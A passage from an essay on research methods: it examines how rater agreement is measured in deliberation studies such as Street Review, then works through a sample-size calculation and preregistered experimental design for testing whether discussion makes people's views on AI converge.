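*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If agreement between single raters is 0.40 and we split the twelve people into three groups of four that don't interact, agreement between the groups' average scores will be about 0.73. A joint rating isn't a simple average, but agreement between joint ratings will rise in the same way if members give some weight to everyone's view.

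The choice of formula can make an even larger difference. Statistical software often offers two versions of the intraclass correlation, one for a single rater and one for the average of the whole panel. In this example, the second version would give 0.89 for the same twelve people's private ratings. The same data could appear as 0.40, 0.73 or 0.89, so a reader comparing two figures has to know that both describe the same unit.

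It would be fairer to compare agreement among the three joint ratings with agreement among the three averages of members' first ratings. Any remaining increase would be harder to explain without the discussion, but it would still come from only three conversations, too few to say much about other conversations. Billot and colleagues warn that estimates of an intraclass correlation are often very imprecise when there are few groups.

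A joint rating also hides disagreement inside the group. One group might give a street a 3 because every member thought it deserved a 3, and another because two people gave up arguing. A second round of private ratings could have distinguished these cases, but the sessions didn't include one.

In the thesis *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, Mushkani (2026) calls individual ratings and group judgments "linked but non-equivalent" and says that they support different kinds of justification. Mushkani adds that agreement can rise after a discussion because of compromise, fatigue or silence, as well as because of the reasons people gave. Fatigue is a realistic possibility given the time available. *Street Review* describes joint ratings of 120 images on four criteria, which would be 480 decisions in three hours, or at most about 22 seconds each. The thesis reports 20 images for its comparison of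 individuals and groups, which would have left more time to talk.

The thesis also handles dependence among the images well. The team took 250 frames at each of 60 points along the streets and gave every frame the rating for its location, which produced 15,000 labelled images. Mushkani counts these as 60 independent units because neighbouring frames show the same place. Counted the same way, the twelve participants would be three independent units, one for each conversation.

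The study's comparisons between kinds of residents are based on even fewer people. *Street Review* averaged the scores within six categories, such as elderly women and people with limited mobility. With twelve people in total, that is two per category, unless some belong to more than one. If two elderly women rate a street lower than two young men do, the difference may have nothing to do with age or gender. The thesis therefore treats such contrasts as descriptions of this sample.

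### A design that could detect convergence

An organiser testing whether discussion brings people's views on AI closer together can work backwards from the size of the effect to the sample size needed. For example, suppose groups of six rate statements about AI from 1 to 7, and the organiser compares how much the spread of ratings within groups falls with and without discussion.

The number of groups a study needs depends on how much the spread of ratings within a group varies by chance. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.87 across all participants, as in the invented group. If the organiser forms groups of six at random, some will happen to contain people with similar ratings and others people with very different ones. The groups' standard deviations will average about 1.78 and typically differ from that by about 0.58. Adjusting for each group's initial spread reduces this variation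 to about 0.50 if people's first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.7.

Each group takes part in only one condition, so the number of groups required per condition is twice the total given by the formula for the charity studies. With a significance threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, that is 15.7/*d*² groups per condition.

| Extra fall in spread due to discussion | Groups per condition | People in total |
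|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14 | 168 |
| 20% | 32 | 384 |
| 10% | 125 | 1,500 |

These figures are rough because they assume that ratings follow a bell curve, but they are still discouraging. An organiser with ten groups, five of which hold a discussion, could reliably detect only a fall in spread of more than half. On four of the five vTaiwan statements, the spread fell by no more than 12%.

The organiser can gain precision without recruiting 1,500 people by choosing five statements in advance and using the average of a group's five standard deviations as the main outcome. If the chance variation in these standard deviations has a correlation of 0.3 between statements, averaging removes more than half of the variance. With 32 groups per condition, the study could then detect a fall of about 13%. It would also need only one test, so it wouldn't need a correction for multiple testing. Average opinion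 on each statement should be near the middle of the scale, so that the ends of the scale don't limit the spread of answers.

To finish with 32 groups per condition, the organiser should start with 40, because the first charity study lost about a fifth of its groups. That makes 80 groups and 480 people. The sequence could be as follows:

1. Two weeks before the event, participants answer the questionnaire privately when they sign up.
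2. On the day, they all log in at the same time, read the same briefing and answer again.
3. Software forms groups of six at random from the people present and assigns half of the groups to a discussion. Members of the other groups spend the same time working through the arguments alone.
4. Everyone answers privately straight afterwards.
5. Everyone answers once more a month later.

Assigning people only after they arrive avoids the uneven dropout that weakened the experiment with two senators' constituents. People in the comparison condition are also assigned to groups of six, but these groups never meet. The spread of answers within them shows how far six people's answers converge without a meeting, including any effect of regression to the mean. The main analysis compares the conditions' answers at step 4, adjusted for those at step 2. The first questionnaire shows how much answers changed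 before anyone spoke, and the last shows whether any convergence lasted.

The number of moderators matters too. If four moderators led ten discussions each, groups with the same moderator might resemble one another, and the results would reflect those four people more than the effects of discussion. A better design would have 20 moderators lead two groups each from the same script. A single AI facilitator would remove the differences between moderators, but the results would then apply only to that facilitator.

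Before the first questionnaire, the organiser should publish the main outcome, the statistical test, and the rules for excluding participants and handling groups that lose a member. The test can be the two-step analysis, with one number per group. The report can include Kendall's W, shifts in average opinion and results for single statements, labelled as exploratory. If the main result isn't significant, the report should give its confidence interval, which shows how much convergence the study could have missed.

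Afterwards, the organiser should publish every person's answers from all four questionnaires, not just averages, with a number for the person, the group and the moderator. The public Street Review dataset, as the thesis describes it, lists scores by demographic category, so readers can't use it to recalculate how far individuals agreed. The organiser can keep names, transcripts and most personal details private, because a participant's age and occupation may be enough for the other five members to recognise them. Members may still recognise each other's answers if they remember who argued for what, so the organiser should ask for consent to publication when people sign up.
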